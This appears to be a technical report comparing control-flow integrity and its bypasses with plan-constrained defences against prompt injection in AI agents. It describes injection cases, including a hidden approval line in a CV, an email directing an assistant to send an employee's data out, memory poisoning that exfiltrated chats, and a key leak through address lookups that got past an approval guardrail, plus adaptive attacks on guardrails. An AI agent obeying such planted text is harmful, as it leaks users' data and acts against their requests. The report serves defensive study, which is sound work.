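# What the history of control-flow integrity and its bypasses suggests about the limits of AI agent guardrails

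## What do corrupted programs and misled AI agents have in common?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) is a defence that checks, while a program runs, that each jump from one piece of code to another follows a map made before the program started. If a jump isn't on the map, CFI stops the program. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005). Over the following years, other researchers showed, for one version after another, how an attacker could still do damage without CFI stopping the program.

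AI agents now face a similar attack. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as email, files or payments. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it can sometimes change what the agent does. Several recent defences borrow from the software work by fixing or limiting the agent's permitted actions before it reads anything an outsider wrote. The history of CFI may therefore help predict where these defences will fail, if the two problems share a cause.

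### Control and data in one memory

A program's control flow is the order in which it runs its instructions. Part of that order is stored in memory as ordinary numbers. When one function calls another, the machine saves a return address, the place in the code to resume once the called function finishes. Programs also keep function pointers, the addresses of functions to call later. Both are code pointers, numbers in the data area that refer to code. Mathias Payer, in the opening chapter of Larsen and Sadeghi's *The Continuing Arms Race* (2018), points out that code pointers share one address space with the program's other data, separated only by the programmer's intentions.

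C and C++, the languages of much of the world's system software, don't enforce those intentions. *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of UC Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, gives a simple example in which a programmer sets aside room for four characters, and C doesn't automatically raise an error when the program accesses memory past the end.

Erlingsson, Younan and Piessens work through the consequences in *Low-Level Software Security by Example* (2010). Their sample function joins two strings in a 16-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The strings "file://" and "foobar" fit, but a longer second string runs past the end of the buffer, and its last characters overwrite the return address a few bytes further on. When the function finishes, the processor reads those characters as a number and jumps to that address, so an attacker can choose the destination through the input. In this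 attack, called a buffer overflow, text that the function should only have compared with another string determines which code runs next.

The Internet worm of 1988 and the Blaster worm of 2003 both used this technique. Attackers can overwrite function pointers in the same way, because C programmers often store them beside buffers in a single data structure. An attacker can sometimes succeed without overwriting a code pointer, for example by changing a flag that records whether the user is an administrator.

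### Instructions and data in one stream of text

The loop an AI agent runs in gives an outsider a way to interfere with it, even though the model has no return address to overwrite. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and one request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

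In Bolin's example, a user asks the model to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file. The file's contents then stay in the prompt, below the user's request, as the model works out its next step, so whoever wrote the file has contributed to the prompt.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which only bring text in, from execution tools, which send emails, write files or run commands. An agent with both can read a stranger's words and then act on them. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change what an agent does by planting text in material it will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's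 system that asks a model to score a CV against the requirements of a job. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this failure as a problem of authority. A web page's author can decide what the page contains, but has no right to redefine the task of a user whose agent visits it.

Real cases are subtler than the CV. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but partway down it tells the recipient's AI assistant that it is fully authorized to submit an employee's name and address to an outside service. The attack worked half the time in a test on ChatGPT in which the user had asked for research on the day's emails.

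The effects of an attack can also outlast the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks, including one on ChatGPT's macOS app. The attacker used an untrusted document or website to plant instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

Injected text can change which tools an agent calls, or it can change only the arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. *AgentSys* (2026) calls these control-flow manipulation and data-flow manipulation. They closely resemble corrupting a program's return address and corrupting its administrator flag, respectively. Kim and colleagues add a case in which the planted material contains no instruction, only a false value that a sensitive operation later uses.

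### A shared cause without a shared repair

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups buffer overflows and prompt injection together. SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as part of a command, and cross-site scripting, in which a browser runs a visitor's text as code, belong to the same group. In all four attacks, one channel carries both control and data, with no structural boundary between them. Telephone networks once had the same weakness because they sent their control tones down the voice line, where callers could forge them.

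Narisetty and colleagues conclude that for the older attacks, "detection lost and structure won". Developers beat SQL injection by adopting parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious queries. The structural repairs for buffer overflows were bounds checks and memory that the processor will not run as code. Narisetty and colleagues list the repair for prompt injection as "open".

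David C accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but considers the comparison dangerous, because it encourages developers to wait for an equivalent fix. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, whereas a language model receives both as a sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. Codex's prompts include labels that rank system text above user text, but the model reads those labels as more input. Persistent attackers have kept getting past explicit markers between instructions and data, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported OpenAI's view that the problem may have no complete solution.

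Another difference counts against a complete repair even in principle. A buffer overflow is a bug in a particular piece of code, and fixing it takes nothing away from the program. But users often want an agent to pick up new instructions halfway through a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is asked to summarise one entry in a project's issue tracker, finds that the entry depends on another, and summarises both. Tool documentation also changes an agent's behaviour, and has to. Corrupted programs and misled agents therefore do share a cause in the channel, but a defender of agents cannot simply close it.

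### Preventing corruption and containing it

Defenders of C programs have long been in a similar position. Complete memory protection exists, but according to Payer, retrofitting bounds checks to C slows programs by about 80%, and catching the use of freed memory slows them by more than 100%. The defenders of most systems therefore accept that some memory corruption will happen.

*Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) divides defences into two kinds. Prevent-the-corruption defences act before an attacker's value can do any harm to the program. Prevent-the-exploit defences allow the corruption but try to limit what the attacker gains from it. The paper's examples of the second kind include non-executable data and stack canaries, random values stored next to a return address and checked by the program before it returns.

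The line between preventing corruption and detecting it is a little blurred. Data-flow integrity checks, each time a program reads a value, that the right piece of code wrote it. Carlini and colleagues count this as prevention, while Payer describes it as allowing corruption and detecting it when the program reads the value.

There is no such doubt about CFI. Abadi and colleagues designed it for an attacker who already has full control of the program's data memory. They grant that this assumption "may seem rather pessimistic", but it means the guarantee does not depend on guessing which bug the attacker will find. CFI leaves both the bug and the corrupted memory in place and restricts where the program can go next. Containment defences usually halt the program after a violation, so an attacker can still crash it.

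Defences for agents divide in the same way. Training a model to ignore planted instructions and filtering suspicious text before the model reads it are both attempts at prevention. These measures help. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. But they do not set an upper limit on the risk. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, under automated attack in coding tasks. The attacker's success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

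Containment assumes that the attack on the model has worked. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email. An operating system should stay secure whatever its user does, and the paper argues that an agent's security mechanisms should likewise hold even when an attacker controls what the model writes. Abadi and colleagues assumed nearly the same kind of attacker, except that theirs controls the program's data memory instead of a model's output.

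Even after a program is corrupted or an agent is misled, the defender can still check each action it tries to take. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a reference monitor, a component that checks every security-relevant action and that nothing can skip or alter. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker will sometimes believe a false story, so the company's software caps the refunds.

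From here on, "guardrail" means a check of that kind, one outside the model that decides what the agent may do. Many people use the word more loosely to include content filters and second models that screen text for attacks. Those belong with training, as methods of prevention. A screening model also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate it too.

One of the eleven attacks exploited a gap in a guardrail of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran one common network command without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and leak them through that command's address lookups. The approval mechanism worked, but its list of exceptions was wrong, so enforcing the same rules more reliably would not have prevented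 the leak.

### When a pattern carries over

A resemblance between two attacks is weak grounds for a forecast, so this report checks whether the cause of each failure pattern in the history of CFI is also present in AI agents. A pattern carries over if its cause is present and a published result shows the pattern in an agent. It is plausible if the cause is present but no such result has been published. It does not carry over if the cause is missing, even if the attacks look alike.

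Corrupted programs and misled AI agents both confuse control with data. For agents, any prompt that mixes a user's request with a stranger's text can cause this confusion. The restructuring email and the attack on ChatGPT's memory are published examples.

Defences inside the model looked strong against fixed sets of attacks but collapsed under adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the particular defence. Guardrails outside the model have also been tested mostly on fixed sets, so their good scores could be misleading in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on one such guardrail, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of privileges. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The trial used one small model and one handmade attack template, so it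 doesn't show that guardrails in general can withstand adaptive attacks. On this evidence alone, it is plausible but not established that guardrails outside the model will fail as the defences inside it did.

The buffer overflow in the 1988 worm worked only on one particular combination of hardware and operating system. On other popular systems of the time, it merely crashed the targeted service because their instruction sets and memory layouts were different. This limited how far the overflow could reach. A misleading email sent to an AI agent can be harder to defend against because it contains no memory addresses to get wrong and its author can reword it without limit.

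## How does control-flow integrity work, and what did its authors say it could not do?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) uses a control-flow graph (CFG), which lists every transfer between steps that the program should be able to make. Small checks in the program's code compare each risky transfer with the graph. Abadi and colleagues proved that the checks work on a simplified machine. Most of the limits they acknowledged come from the graph.

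### Labels and checks

Most control transfers need no check. When a programmer calls a function by name, the compiler puts the destination in the code, where an attacker who controls only data can't change it. Indirect transfers are the dangerous ones, because the program computes their destinations as it runs. They include every return, every call through a function pointer, and jumps to computed addresses.

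Abadi and colleagues rewrite the program's machine code to insert a label at every permitted destination of an indirect transfer. The label is a number that has no effect when the processor reaches it. Just before each indirect transfer, they insert a check that compares the label at the destination with the expected number. The transfer goes ahead if the two match; otherwise, the program stops.

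Destinations share a label when the same set of instructions can reach them, so the check can confirm only that a transfer lands on a destination with the right label.

Processors of the time had no label instruction, so the authors used an existing one, a hint that the program may soon need the memory at a given address. They put the label in place of the address.

An attacker could wait for a check to pass and then change the destination before the program uses it. To prevent this, the rewritten code first copies the destination into a register, a storage slot inside the processor. It then checks that copy and jumps to it, so a later change to memory doesn't affect the jump. The label and the number it must match are both part of the code, so the attacker can't forge either by changing data memory.

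Rewriting machine code is easy to get wrong, so the design includes a separate, much simpler verifier that confirms the finished program has every label and check in place. This exposes mistakes in the rewriting before the program runs.

### The sort2 example

The paper illustrates this with a function called sort2, which sorts two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. It first calls a general sorting function, sort, on *a* and passes it a pointer to lt, a function that tests whether one number is less than another. It then calls sort on *b* with a pointer to gt, which tests for "greater than". To compare two numbers, sort calls whichever function it received.

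The two calls from sort2 to sort are direct and need no check. The remaining transfers are indirect and have the arbitrary labels 17, 23 and 55.

| Indirect transfer | Label it must find | Where it may land |
|---|---|---|
| sort calls its comparison function | 17 | The start of lt or the start of gt |
| lt or gt returns | 23 | The point in sort just after the comparison |
| sort returns | 55 | The point in sort2 after the first call, or the point after the second |

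These labels rule out many jump targets. If an attacker overwrites the pointer to the comparison function, the program will not jump into the middle of a function, because no label 17 is there. It will not jump to the start of sort either, which has no label because other code reaches it only by direct calls.

But the checks still allow the attacker to replace lt with gt while the program sorts list *a*, so the list comes out in the wrong order. They also allow the attacker to redirect the return from sort, because both return points in sort2 have label 55. If sort returns from its first call to the point after the second, sort2 finishes without sorting list *b*. If it returns from its second call to the point after the first, sort2 sorts list *b* again.

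The harm is slight in a sorting routine, but a common library function in a large program may have hundreds of callers, and labels alone would let it return to any of them.

More careful labelling doesn't help, because sort has a single return instruction that serves both calls. Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016) point out in their survey, *Control-Flow Integrity: Precision, Security, and Performance*, that even the most precise analysis done in advance can only list all the callers, because the right one depends on which call is in progress.

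A defender could give each caller its own copy of sort, with its own label for the return. Abadi and colleagues considered this kind of duplication. At the limit, a defender would have to copy nearly every function into every place that calls it.

### A second stack for returns

The better fix is a shadow stack, which saves a protected second copy of each return address as the program makes calls and ensures that each function returns to its caller.

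When sort2 first calls sort, added code places the correct return address on top of the shadow stack. Each time sort calls lt, the code adds another address, then removes it when lt returns. When sort finishes, the top entry is again the point after the first call in sort2, so the program removes that entry and jumps to it. An attacker may have overwritten the return address on the ordinary stack, but the program no longer uses that copy, so the false returns in the example are impossible.

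Replacing lt with gt still works. The shadow stack protects returns, while calls through pointers continue to rely on labels.

In the 2005 design, returns use the shadow copy of the return address without checking the original on the ordinary stack. Traditional designs compare the two and stop the program if they differ. *SoK* (Burow, Zhang and Payer, 2018), a comparison of shadow stack designs, found that skipping this check makes the program faster without making it less secure. It also describes a small gap in designs that copy the return address at the start of the called function. The address is briefly on the ordinary stack before it is copied, and an attacker with precise timing could change it there. The 2005 code avoids this gap because the caller writes the address to the shadow stack directly from its own instructions.

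A shadow stack is harder to protect than labels, which can stay in read-only memory because they never change. The shadow stack changes with every call and return, so it must be writable by the program but not by the attacker.

Abadi and colleagues use a shadow stack to supply precision that CFI's labels lack. They put it in a separate memory segment, which the program can reach only through a register that Windows applications don't otherwise use. The verifier confirms that only the added code uses that register. This protection depends on CFI's label checks. On x86 processors, the bytes in the middle of a long instruction can form a different instruction, and without those checks an attacker might jump there and point the register somewhere else.

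Calls and returns don't always pair up. When a program hits an error, it may abandon several unfinished functions at once and resume in an earlier one. Carlini and colleagues note that practical shadow stacks often allow for this by letting a function return to any caller still on the stack. An attacker can then make the program skip some unfinished work, but can't send it to a call site that isn't waiting for a return.

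### What the proof covers

In a companion paper, *A Theory of Secure Control Flow*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues state exactly what the label checks guarantee. They model a simple computer whose state has four parts: code memory *Mc*, data memory *Md*, registers *R*, and the program counter *pc*, which holds the address of the next instruction.

The computer can take two kinds of step. In a normal step, it executes one instruction. In an attack step, the attacker replaces the contents of data memory with anything at all and changes most of the registers:

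(*Mc*, *Md*, *R*, *pc*) → (*Mc*, *Md′*, *R′*, *pc*)

In the model, the attacker can't change the code, the program counter or three registers reserved for the checks. The attacker can act at any moment, including halfway through a check.

Let succ(*pc*) be the set of addresses the CFG allows the program to go to from *pc*. The theorem is that if a correctly labelled program starts at its first instruction and passes through any states *S₀* → *S₁* → … → *Sₙ*, every step is either an attack step, which leaves *pc* unchanged, or a step to an address in succ(*pc*). The proof is by induction on the steps.

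So the program never makes a transfer that is missing from its control-flow graph, whatever the attacker writes into data memory. For example, if the graph has no path to the library routine that launches other programs, an attacker can't make the program run that routine.

But the theorem covers each step separately. When sort returns from its first call to the point after the second call, the theorem still holds, because the graph permits that address. It also holds for any graph, even one that lets every indirect call reach every function.

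The guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

- **Unique labels.** The bit pattern of a label must not appear anywhere else in the code, or the attacker could jump to the accidental match. With 32-bit labels this is easy to arrange.
- **Non-writable code.** The program must not be able to change its own code while it runs. Otherwise the attacker could simply overwrite a check.
- **Non-executable data.** The processor must refuse to run data as code. Otherwise the attacker could write the expected label into data memory, put new instructions after it and jump there, and the check would pass.

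The registers that the checks use must also be safe from tampering. The operating system can usually ensure this, as long as the program can't make system calls that turn off the other protections.

Abadi and colleagues warn that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities", and their first two assumptions are hard to meet in programs that generate code as they run or load unanticipated libraries. But they argue that most software is fairly static. Even the Apache web server, which users can extend with modules, reads the list of modules from configuration files before it starts.

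The proof also leaves out many features of real computers, including threads, virtual memory and libraries loaded at run time. The authors did not attempt a proof for x86 processors, which ran their prototype. They expected one to be possible but laborious, with diminishing returns. The case for CFI on actual Windows programs therefore rested partly on how closely the prototype resembled the model and partly on tests.

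### What it cost and what it stopped

The prototype worked on compiled Windows programs and needed no source code. Building the graph and rewriting a program took about ten seconds, and the rewritten file was 8% larger on average. On a standard set of demanding benchmark programs, CFI increased running time by 0% to 45%, with an average of 16%.

The authors considered this slowdown tolerable, and it compared well with the alternatives. Control-flow integrity slowed a program called crafty the most, by 45%. Program Shepherding, an earlier defence that runs the program through an interpreter, slowed it by more than 100%.

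Adding the shadow stack raised the average overhead to 21%. The increase was small partly because returns no longer needed label checks. Earlier protected shadow stacks had slowed programs by 729% to 1,900%.

To test security, the authors analyzed several well-known attacks by hand, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. They concluded that CFI would have stopped nearly all of them, because those attacks depended on a transfer that the program should never make. They also ran 18 tests from an existing suite of buffer overflow attacks, extended with newer techniques, and none succeeded.

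One of their examples was a short function that finds the median of a list. They built attacks on it that worked even on a version of Windows with non-executable data. The attacks first redirected a call to a comparison function so that it jumped to four bytes in the middle of another function. CFI blocks that first jump, even with a very rough control-flow graph.

These results are good evidence that CFI stopped the attacks of 2005, but weaker evidence about how it would handle later attacks, since nobody had designed the 2005 attacks with CFI in mind. The authors themselves wrote that small changes in a system's details can defeat a particular attack without making the system any more secure.

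The exceptions were the Nimda worm and a few similar attacks. They exploited programs that misread an input string, such as a web address, and therefore launched a command shell or another dangerous program. The attacker didn't need to divert the program from its control-flow graph, because the graph already included the path to the shell.

Abadi and colleagues wrote in their introduction that CFI is "not a panacea" and does not prevent attacks that stay within the permitted graph. They cited researchers who had argued that same year that attacks on ordinary data, which leave code pointers alone, were a realistic threat. In the companion paper, they likewise acknowledge that their theorems "do not directly say that nothing bad will ever happen".

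They did sketch a way to narrow the gap. A program could keep a protected history of its transfers and apply rules to the whole sequence, such as requiring that one function run no more often than another. They thought such rules might prevent some "confused deputy" attacks, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its own authority. They also believed that even the simplest CFI was quite effective against outside attackers.

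### Why the graph allows too much

The more unnecessary transfers the graph contains, the more an attacker can do without leaving it. In practice it always contains some, because CFI will stop a program during normal operation if the graph is missing a transfer the program needs. Anyone building a graph therefore has to include every transfer that might be legitimate.

The 2005 prototype allowed each indirect call to reach any function whose address the program uses as a value. This is less precise than the sort2 diagram, in which the comparison call can reach only lt and gt. Labels can also allow extra destinations, since the simplest way to handle two overlapping groups of destinations is to merge them.

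Burow, Carr and colleagues show how excess targets arise with a few lines of code. A function reads an input. If the input is nonzero, it sets a pointer to a function called foo and calls foo through the pointer. Otherwise it does the same with a function called bar. Each call has only one possible target, but foo and bar take the same type of argument and return the same type of result, so an analysis that matches functions by type permits both targets at both calls. An analysis that follows the order of the statements would get this case right, but every known method permits excess targets in some cases.

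The survey also cites a 2001 study by Mock and colleagues, in which analyzing programs before running them narrowed a pointer to a single target in 14% of cases. When the researchers ran the programs, 97% of pointers had only one target. Not all of this large gap is error, because a test run covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, while the graph has to cover them all. The study also used fairly simple forms of analysis.

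Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025) still described the problem as an open research challenge in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, two decades after the first CFI paper. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, matches functions by type. If an indirect call expects a function that takes one integer and returns a pointer, any function of that type counts as a valid target.

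Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers*, measured the effect at one call in the web server nginx. In their test runs the call reached 25 different functions, while matching by type allowed 41. They also tried a standard method that traces pointer values through a program, but it found no targets because it could not follow the values through an array. For CFI that result would be far worse than 16 extra targets, because CFI would block the call and nginx would stop while setting up its modules.

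Their own method found exactly the 25. Across 14 programs, it cut the average number of targets per call from 25.9 to 5.2 while including 98% of the targets they had observed. That is very useful for finding bugs, one of their aims, but a defence that halts the program at every unlisted transfer would also halt it on legitimate calls to the other 2%.

Better analysis will keep removing transfers that no ordinary run of a program would make, but it can't remove the choice between lt and gt. An ordinary run of sort2 uses both from the same call in sort, so even a perfect control-flow graph must include both.

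## How do plan-constrained agents borrow these ideas?

A defender can work out a C program's control-flow graph from its code. An AI agent has no equivalent code to analyse, because its model usually chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one. Kim and colleagues compare an agent's workflow, the sequence of actions it takes, to the code of traditional software. In the most flexible agents, the model writes that workflow as it goes. Plan-constrained agents fix or limit the workflow before the model reads untrusted text, so the defender can enforce those limits.

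In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do. The simplest lets the model pick from a list of ready-made actions, such as fetching a link to a customer's last order, but never shows it the results. This prevents text planted in the results from affecting the model, but the model also can't use any information in them.

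### Fixing the plan first

The plan-then-execute design lets the agent read the results of its tool calls, but the model lists the calls it will need as soon as the user makes a request. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan has two calls. The first reads today's calendar, and the second emails John's address, with the body left blank until the agent has read the calendar.

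Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in a calendar entry. They can't add a third call to the plan, and they can't change the recipient, because the plan already contains John's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this protection as a form of "control flow integrity". The attacker can still change the body of the email to anything.

They expect the design to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since which actions it takes, and in what order, should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. But some ordinary requests need a flexible plan. To tell a user's regular collaborators about a vacation, the agent has to send an unknown number of emails to people it hasn't yet identified. The plan then needs a loop, and the recipients come from the mailbox, where outsiders can put text.

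### Separating the planner from the reader

In a single-model agent, the same model reads the attacker's text and fills in the blanks. The dual-model pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the actions and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

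For example, the privileged model may need an email address from a document. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the orchestrator stores it under a name such as $VAR. The privileged model can then write a call that sends an email to $VAR, and the orchestrator fills in the address only when it makes the call. The privileged model never receives the address or any instruction hidden in the document, though such an instruction may cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address.

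Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a fuller version, code-then-execute, in which the privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and sends text to quarantined models.

In CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind, a privileged model writes a Python program after seeing only the user's request and descriptions of the environment. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values depend on which (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) adds that CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, then checks these records against a policy for each tool. Narisetty and colleagues label the combination "capabilities + CFI". When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no tool policies, the fixed program still protected each agent's control flow, but protecting the arguments passed to tools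 depends on someone writing the right policies.

### Paying an invoice

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, shows what a fixed plan can and can't do when a user says "pay the invoice in my inbox". SPA calls its planner once for each request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between branches, or repeat steps in a loop. A plan for the invoice might look like this:

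| Step | What carries it out | Where its inputs come from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | Email tool | The user's request |
| Extract the account number and amount | Quarantined model | The email |
| Make the payment | Payment tool | The email, through the quarantined model |
| Report the payment | Display step | The payment tool's result |

Before any step runs, a checker confirms that the plan is well formed and tests how information would flow through it. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it exactly as written and can't add, remove or reorder steps. If the plan fails, SPA ends the request without telling the planner why. Girrens and Wang chose this because a planner that kept revising a rejected plan might eventually get an unsafe one accepted.

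Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads the email. Even if the instruction influences its output, that model has no tools, and its answer must fit a form with fields for an account number and an amount. The attack fails because the plan has no forwarding step.

A fixed plan does not prevent an attack in which the email contains no hidden instruction, only a false account number. The plan is still correct and every tool call is one the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. When Girrens and Wang tested SPA with its information-flow check turned off, the few successful attacks also passed through the quarantined model's output, causing three unauthorised transfers and one unauthorised password change.

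The information-flow check addresses this weakness with labels. Suppose there are only two levels of trust, 0 for untrusted and 1 for trusted. Let *I*(*x*) be the level of a value *x*, and let *R*(*f*) be the level that tool *f* requires. If a call uses the values *x₁* to *xₙ*, the check permits it only if

*R*(*f*) ≤ min(*I*(*pc*), *I*(*x₁*), …, *I*(*xₙ*))

Here *I*(*pc*) is the trust level of whatever determined that the step should run, such as a branch condition. A single untrusted input blocks a call that requires trust. Passing a value through the quarantined model doesn't raise its trust level, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

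If the payment tool requires level 1, the checker rejects the invoice plan before the agent searches the inbox. It would also reject the plan for an honest invoice, because the label depends on where the account number came from, not on whether it is correct. SPA has no way to endorse the number, which would mean treating it as trusted for a stated use after deliberately verifying it. The user must therefore either leave the check on and be unable to pay any invoice with this plan, or turn it off and let the agent pay whatever account is in the email.

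*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a form of endorsement in which trusted code takes a narrow value from untrusted text, validates it and releases it for one field of a tool call. A file path from an error log, for instance, may fill the path field but may not determine which tool is called or whether the action is approved. For the invoice, such code might look up the account in a list of suppliers the user already trusts. The protection would then depend on that list and on the code that reads it.

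SPA also covers requests that refer to earlier ones. In Girrens and Wang's example, the agent retrieves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. SPA stores Monday's values with their labels and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of them. A planted instruction in the stored values therefore can't reach Tuesday's planner, and the account number stays untrusted.

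### Permitted graphs

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the planner draw a graph of tool calls. An arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's result. If some of a call's arguments are still unknown, the agent marks the call as pending and fills them in when it reaches that call. The payment in the invoice example would be pending until the agent had read the email.

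If the agent finds that it needs more information, it may add calls to read-only tools to this graph. An and colleagues argue that these calls are safe because they don't carry out actions such as transferring money. That argument is reasonable for changes to the user's accounts but weaker for secrets. In the Claude Code leak described earlier, secret keys left through address lookups, which also look like reading.

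An and colleagues also recognise that a graph can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task already needs. If the user wants to pay for an order, a planted instruction to transfer money to another account needs only the payment call that is already in the graph. To counter this, they prompt the agent, when it reaches a pending call, to handle any instructions it has found by making a separate call first. IPIGuard doesn't run that separate call, but returns a made-up result as if it had. The planted instruction then appears to have been dealt with, and the agent goes back to filling in the real payment according to the user's request.

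The decoy relies on the model treating the planted instruction as a separate task, so it is not part of the graph's enforcement. It also doesn't help when an invoice gives the wrong account number but contains no planted instruction.

ControlValve, the defence in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, explicitly follows CFI. It generates graphs of permitted control flow for multi-agent systems and enforces them along with contextual rules.

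### Privilege rules for each call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) constrains an agent with a policy instead of a fixed plan. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools depending on the arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is alice. When the agent requests a call, ordinary code checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules. If no rule matches, the code blocks the call. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

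The policy can change during a task, so the agent can handle requests that no one could plan for in advance. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". A language model writes the first policy from the request alone, so the policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model then proposes rules that allow the agent to read email, look up Slack details and post messages. Once the agent finds that the user's Slack name is alice, the model proposes restricting posts to that name.

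Progent doesn't simply accept these proposals. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must not allow anything that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks this. It accepts a change that restricts Slack posts to alice, but a change that adds the right to read email needs approval.

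In the example, one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Even if the policy-writing model follows it and proposes a rule that allows the email, the solver detects that the rule expands the policy, and the approver can refuse it. The approver may be a person or a preset rule. A user can also set it to accept everything, in which case the solver still detects the expansion but nothing blocks it.

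An and colleagues think users shouldn't ask an agent to act on whatever an email contains. Once a user authorises this, a planted instruction looks like part of the task. Progent accepts such requests, which makes it more useful than a fixed plan for these tasks, but it leaves the approver with the hardest decision, which is telling planted instructions from legitimate ones.

In the invoice example, comparing the policies can miss a wrong account number. The user's request names no account, so the first policy might allow payments to any account. After the agent reads the email, a new rule might limit payments to the account given there. That rule would only narrow the policy, so it would take effect without approval, even if the account didn't belong to the supplier. If the first policy allowed no payments, the new rule would need approval, and the approver would have to judge whether the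 account number was right.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't defend against attacks on the text the agent writes, or against attacks that need only the privileges of the user's task, such as tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product among several valid options.

### How closely the designs match CFI

| In software | In a plan-constrained agent | Where the match is loose |
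|---|---|---|
| Control-flow graph | The plan, or the calls a policy allows | A language model usually writes it for each request |
| Indirect transfer | Tool call | A tool call also has arguments, which can cause harm even when the tool is right |
| Inserted check | Monitor or interpreter | An interpreter that runs a fixed plan doesn't wait for a model to propose the next call |
| Code the attacker can't overwrite | A plan that untrusted text can't change | Untrusted text may reach the planner before it writes the plan |

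Peters-Gill and colleagues define an agent as having control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, and the result of a tool call may decide which branch the agent takes. Untrusted data can therefore determine which of the plan's paths the agent takes, which they call branch steering, but it can't create a new path. The choice between lt and gt in sort2 was also branch steering.

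In one respect, a fixed plan is stricter than the label checks of Abadi and colleagues, which let sort return to the wrong place in sort2. SPA's interpreter tracks its own position in the plan, and nothing in an email can move it to a different step. A plan without branches or loops has only one possible path. Progent is looser because its rules don't specify the order or number of the calls they allow.

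A larger difference is how the graph is produced. Abadi and colleagues computed theirs from a finished program by a fixed procedure. A language model may produce two different plans for requests that differ only in wording, and either plan could omit a necessary step or include an unnecessary one. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a reference monitor is supposed to be small enough to verify, and that this requirement is harder to meet when a language model writes the policy. SPA's checker can verify that a plan is well formed and obeys the flow rules, but not that it does what the user meant. The verifier in the 2005 design likewise couldn't check whether the graph was a good one.

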